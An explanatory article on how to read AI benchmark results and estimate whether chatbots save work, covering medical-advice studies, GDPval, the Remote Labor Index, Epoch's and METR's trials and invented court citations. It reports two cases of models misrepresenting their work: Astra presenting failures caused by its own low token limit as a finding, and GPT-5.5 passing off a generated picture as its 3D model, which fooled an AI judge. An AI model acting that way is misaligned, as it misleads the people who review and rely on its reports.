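Randall's article gives no pass rate for human advisers. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* compares human advisers with language models, but on a different task. Researchers gave 190 professional advisers and nine models the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios with lower returns than the advisers did, though the advisers' fees would have cancelled out much of the difference in returns. A model could do well in this study and badly in Saturn's,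 or the reverse, because choosing a portfolio takes different abilities from listing every rule that applies.

### "Highly problematic" medical answers

In June 2026 the Irish Times reported that a fifth of chatbots' answers to medical questions in a test were "highly problematic" (Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*). Researchers had run the test on ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 16 months earlier, in February 2025, and the journal BMJ Open published the study in April 2026.

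The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, areas where misinformation is common. The researchers wrote them to resemble common queries but also to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) adds that two experts in each field rated the answers. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm.

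Five chatbots each answered 50 questions. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. About 40 of the 50 highly problematic answers came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. The chatbots did much better on prompts with a fixed set of possible responses. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the researchers warned their adversarial approach may have overstated the problem.

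The study is good evidence that leading questions could draw dangerous advice from the chatbots of early 2025. It doesn't show that a fifth of people who ask a current chatbot about their health will get such advice.

Other questions and newer models produced different results. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all 11 myths tested, at default settings and even when the user claimed to believe them. The myths were famous and many websites debunk them, so the test was probably easy.

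*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on a wrist injury. It found inaccurate or misleading statements in eight of 44 answers, or 18%. That is close to the one-fifth in the newspaper, but the researchers judged none of the answers potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the faulty answers, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Because each chatbot gave only 11 answers, one with no faulty answers could still have a true error rate above 20%.

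### Questions to ask about a result

Anyone who reads that a chatbot has passed or failed a test can ask:

- Did the questions come from real users, or did somebody choose them because models or people find them hard?
- Could the model search the web, run code and keep its earlier reasoning, and did its rivals have the same help?
- Did "wrong" include incomplete answers, refusals or bad citations, and did the instructions encourage guessing?
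- Which version of the model did the testers use, when and at what setting, and can the public use it?
- How did people do on the same questions, and does the human figure describe an average person, an expert or a group?
- Could the model have seen the questions before?
- Are there enough questions and repeated runs to rule out luck?

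## What the limits imply for useful work

People often cite test results when they argue about whether a chatbot can do somebody's job. Some say that chatbots can't do useful work because they make mistakes, which assumes that useful work requires making none. Others say that chatbots can do experts' jobs because they score above the experts, which assumes that doing well on the test is enough to do the job.

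The first argument holds for some tasks, but only those where a mistake makes the work worthless or where finding and fixing mistakes takes longer than doing the work by hand. Firms employ trainee accountants, who also make mistakes, because a senior accountant can check a set of accounts faster than prepare one. A chatbot can be useful for the same reason.

The second argument holds only if the test covers what the job requires, which is a question of construct validity. A law exam gives every candidate a complete question, whereas a practising lawyer has to find out what the client wants, notice that a contract is missing from the file, and decide when a point is too uncertain to rely on. An average score also counts all errors equally, though one missed deadline can harm a client more than many clumsy sentences.

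### The fallacy of composition

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was still testing internally, had solved ten open problems in mathematics. Some commentators concluded that AI would soon be good at everything. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this a fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of a part is true of the whole. A brilliant mathematician may be a poor writer, and IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but failed as a tool for treating cancer.

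Marcus also gives a reason to expect mathematics to be a special case. Programs can verify a proof, and they can generate any number of practice problems with answers that are certain to be right. Nobody can do either for a military strategy. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, adds that OpenAI had not said how many problems Astra attempted, which matters because ten successes out of ten would be much more impressive than ten out of thousands.

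One reply is that the inference can be reasonable without being certain, because if abilities tend to improve together, success at mathematics makes success elsewhere more likely. Results published after Astra's release give some support to both sides. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's capabilities index and 164 on the software part, just behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. OpenAI also reports that Astra improved at operating a computer, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor.

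Another reply is that some of the critics' specific doubts have held up poorly. Davis wrote that the problem of turning human mathematics into strictly formal code did not seem close to being solved. Three months later, the Riemann proof came as Lean code. But this example is still from mathematics, so it doesn't answer the critics' main charge.

Marcus is right that the ten proofs didn't show Astra could do other work. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer to the car wash question doesn't show that a model is useless.

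### When a draft is worth having

Whether a chatbot's mistakes outweigh its benefits depends on a few quantities that people can estimate. Let H be the time a task takes by hand, c the time it takes to check a chatbot's draft, p the chance that the draft is right, and d the share of bad drafts that checking catches. L is the cost of a bad draft that nobody catches, converted into working time. If the user redoes each rejected draft by hand, the expected cost of using the chatbot is

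c + (1 − p)dH + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

Suppose the task takes 60 minutes by hand and checking a draft takes 10. Suppose also that 80% of drafts are right and that checking catches 90% of the bad ones. The user then rejects 18% of drafts. Redoing those by hand adds an average of 10.8 minutes per task, which brings the total to 20.8 minutes. The user still accepts a bad draft 2% of the time.

The chatbot therefore saves 39.2 minutes per task but adds an expected loss of 2% of L, where L is the loss from a missed error in minutes. It is worth using unless L exceeds 39.2/0.02 = 1,960 minutes, or about 33 hours. For someone whose time is worth £30 an hour, that is roughly £1,000.

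The table changes one number at a time. If the loss from a missed error would exceed the figure in the last column, the user should do the task by hand.

| Change to the example | Average time | Tasks with a missed error | Highest tolerable cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 min | 2% | 33 hours |
| Checking takes 5 minutes | 15.8 min | 2% | 37 hours |
| Checking takes 20 minutes | 30.8 min | 2% | 24 hours |
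| Checking takes 40 minutes | 50.8 min | 2% | 8 hours |
| Checking catches 50% of bad drafts | 16.0 min | 10% | 7 hours |
| Checking catches 99% of bad drafts | 21.9 min | 0.2% | 318 hours |
| The draft is right 50% of the time | 37.0 min | 5% | 8 hours |
| The draft is right 95% of the time | 12.7 min | 0.5% | 158 hours |

Checking time matters most when a missed error does little harm. If checking takes more than 49 minutes, the chatbot saves no time even if missed errors do no harm at all. The catch rate matters most when a missed error would waste many hours. Halving the checking time raises the tolerable loss per missed error only from 33 hours to 37, while raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% raises it almost tenfold.

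In this example, a chatbot that is wrong half the time still saves 23 minutes per task, so a chatbot can be useful even if it often makes mistakes.

Careless checking looks like an improvement to a manager who records only time. When the user catches 50% of errors instead of 90%, the average time falls from 20.8 minutes to 16 because the user redoes fewer drafts, but the user misses five times as many errors.

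Some drafts aren't worth checking. Checking takes 20.8 minutes on average, including the rework, and prevents an error in 18% of tasks, so it is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than about two hours. Someone asking for birthday party ideas can reasonably skip it.

The example assumes that people never make mistakes when they work by hand. If they make an undetected error 2% of the time, the chatbot adds only 0.36 percentage points to the error rate, from slips in the redone drafts. The tolerable loss from an error then rises from 33 hours to about 181. A fair comparison requires the human error rate, which organisations often don't know.

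Reviewers may not know what share of errors they catch, but they can measure it by planting errors. Confluence (2026) describes an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and a team from Boston Consulting Group in which people had 20 minutes to review five documents with known errors. The researchers told some that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that an "AI employee" had, and others that a person had.

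### Benchmarks built from real work

OpenAI published GDPval in 2025 to test models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. In April 2026 OpenAI reported about 85% for GPT-5.5.

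The GDPval paper also estimated how much time a model would save, using a version of the calculation above. A task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's work took 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert but matched the expert's quality only 38.8% of the time. An expert who reviewed every draft and redid the bad ones would need about 361 minutes per task on average, a saving of 11%. If GPT-5 matched the expert 85% of the time and the other times stayed the same, the average would be about 174 minutes. Both estimates assume that the reviewer catches every bad draft.

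GPT-5.5 did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work. Human evaluators decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as that of the professional who originally did the project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. The 240 projects came from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and took a professional a median of 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

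The gap between 85% and 6.3% probably has more to do with the kind of work than with the standard for success. The standard can't explain most of the gap, because both benchmarks compare the model with a professional. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, and each task comes with the information needed to do it. The Remote Labor Index includes animation, architecture, audio and 3D models, which often require specialist software. Project length doesn't seem to be the reason, because success on the index didn't fall for projects that took people longer. For the same reason, time horizons can't summarise performance on this kind of work.

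When the index appeared in October 2025, the best rate was 2.5%. The best rate rose more than sixfold in under nine months, partly because the test setup improved. The newer agents could operate graphical programs, and a second agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two, because its tokens cost more.

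Neither success rate applies to the economy as a whole. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few areas. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate for this reason. That makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but it means the benchmark doesn't measure how well AI does an estate agent's work.

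The legal AI company Harvey applies a stricter rule in its benchmark, which gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. Small error rates compound under this rule, as they do over the steps of a long task. The rule makes sense even for a memo with 19 good citations and one bad one, because a lawyer who finds one invented case can no longer trust the others and has to look them all up, losing much of the time saved.

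### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and they didn't meet Epoch's standard either.

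A score of 65% doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job, because the criteria they met may have been the easy ones. In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and reported the failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Errors like this lower the catch rate, because finding them requires examining the experiment as well as the report.

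The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from.

Epoch dropped one task from its test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. Because tasks leave the test once models master them, the test is a poor measure of how much of the work AI can do.

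### Results from programmers and researchers

A benchmark compares a model's work with a person's. To find out whether people work faster with AI, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't.

In early 2025, METR measured how AI tools affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI tools, which mostly ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

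The result fits the calculation. The programmers knew their code well, so H was small. Because they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, they also spent time reading and fixing code they then threw away. Their mistaken estimates are a reason not to rely on surveys in which workers report how much time AI saves them.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Some programmers declined to take part because they were no longer willing to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought its figures understated the benefit and began redesigning the experiment.

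The trials cover models that are now old. For newer ones, the most detailed figures come from AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how agents do when the company's own researchers give them work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

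| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A success rate of 46% can already save time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and checking catches 90% of failures. If a person redoes those by hand, the average time falls from 180 minutes to about 117. OpenAI's researchers may save more, because they can often fix a failing attempt with one instruction instead of starting again.

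The increase since March may not come entirely from better models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The success rate would rise if they learned to delegate only suitable tasks, even with the same model, and fall if they delegated more ambitious ones. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers to 79% for watching training runs for problems.

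OpenAI is close to a best case for delegating work to agents, since its staff understand the models unusually well and have few limits on how much they use them. According to Fortune (2026), several teams there stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handle much of it. But most users delegated to agents sparingly, and only a few were comfortable running many at once.

Figures on use are easier to find than figures on success. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of people using Codex, its coding agent, asked for something that would take a person over an hour. This shows what people hope agents can do, but not how often Codex succeeded.

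### Medical advice with a person in the middle

A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to help the person who asks. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

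Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The models alone identified the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for the people using them.

The conversations show how the models' knowledge failed to reach participants. Participants often left out symptoms, and in 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Sometimes a model suggested the right condition among several, but the participant chose a wrong one. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

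The participants were healthy volunteers acting out a description. A person who is really ill knows more about the symptoms and has more reason to keep asking. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the trial shows why a company should base p in the cost calculation on how often its own customers or staff succeed with the model, rather than on a benchmark score, which can be far higher.

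The same chatbot can be useful to a doctor and risky for a patient who asks it a medical question. The doctor can reject an implausible diagnosis in seconds, but the patient may be unable to tell it from a good one.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can check a citation in minutes, yet courts keep finding invented ones. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of decisions in which a court dealt with material that AI had made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It had more than 1,200 entries by April 2026, most of them from the United States.

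The count can't be read as an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, or how many false citations went unnoticed. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves and may not have known how to look up a judgment.

In a California appeal decided in 2025, 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, and the court fined the lawyer $10,000. The lawyer could have avoided the fine by looking up the quotations, which would have taken perhaps two or three hours. A more accurate model might make this failure to check more common, because people check less when they rarely find anything wrong.

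When someone files a chatbot's output in court without checking it, that person usually faces the consequences. When a company's chatbot answers customers, its mistakes may hurt the customer instead. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts the best-known such dispute. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. It told Moffatt to buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy and refused to pay.

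Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" in February 2024 and held the airline liable. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. But the same reasoning would apply to a more expensive mistake. In 2025 a Hamburg court took a similar view of xAI, the company behind Grok, and ordered it to stop spreading a false claim Grok had made about a campaign group's funding.

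Companies don't always lose lawsuits over their chatbots' false answers. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed the answer, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares has much less reason to doubt the answer.

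Where courts hold a company responsible, its customers' losses become part of L, and a support chatbot that seemed to save money may no longer do so. The company can have the chatbot quote the policy from an approved page, or it can pass refund questions to a person.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

In this evidence, models tend to do best where a program can check the result or a person can see at a glance whether it is right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but most evidence of fast progress towards AI that can do AI research comes from tasks whose results are easy to verify. In their first test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that agents wrote.

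Chatbots are likely to be more useful for tasks whose results are easy to verify, both because training by automatic marking favours those tasks and because checking the results is quicker and more reliable. The proof assistant Lean checks proofs with almost no human time and catches practically every invalid one, so a system that writes proofs in Lean can be useful even if it fails 99 times out of 100. With a research plan, an expert may need hours to find the flaw and may still miss it. Open-ended work is therefore harder to automate than easily verified work, even when the model is equally good at both.

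Epoch's results fit this view, as does METR's finding that none of the models' designs for a research test were good enough to use. OpenAI's figures fit it less well, because agents succeeded far more often at watching training runs, which takes some judgement, than at writing code to run models, which engineers can test. A task's difficulty depends on more than how easily the result can be checked.

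Whether the gap is growing is less clear. Suppose models go from 50% to 98% on a verifiable benchmark while the Remote Labor Index goes from 2.5% to 15.8%. The difference grows from 47.5 points to about 82, but the ratio between the scores falls from 20 to about 6, so the answer depends on the measure. Once the verifiable benchmark is saturated, the gap in points will shrink as the Remote Labor Index rises, even if models keep improving faster at verifiable work. The rejected papers don't settle the question either, since one round of tests can reveal a gap but can't show whether it is growing.

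Some open-ended requests can be made verifiable. A programmer can do this by writing thorough tests before asking for code, and a company can do it by writing a checklist for its reports. This works only if passing the check means the work is good.

The Center for AI Safety found out how hard it is to check AI work when it built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge agreed with human evaluators that older models had an overall success rate of about 3%. It was much too generous to newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. The model itself was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.
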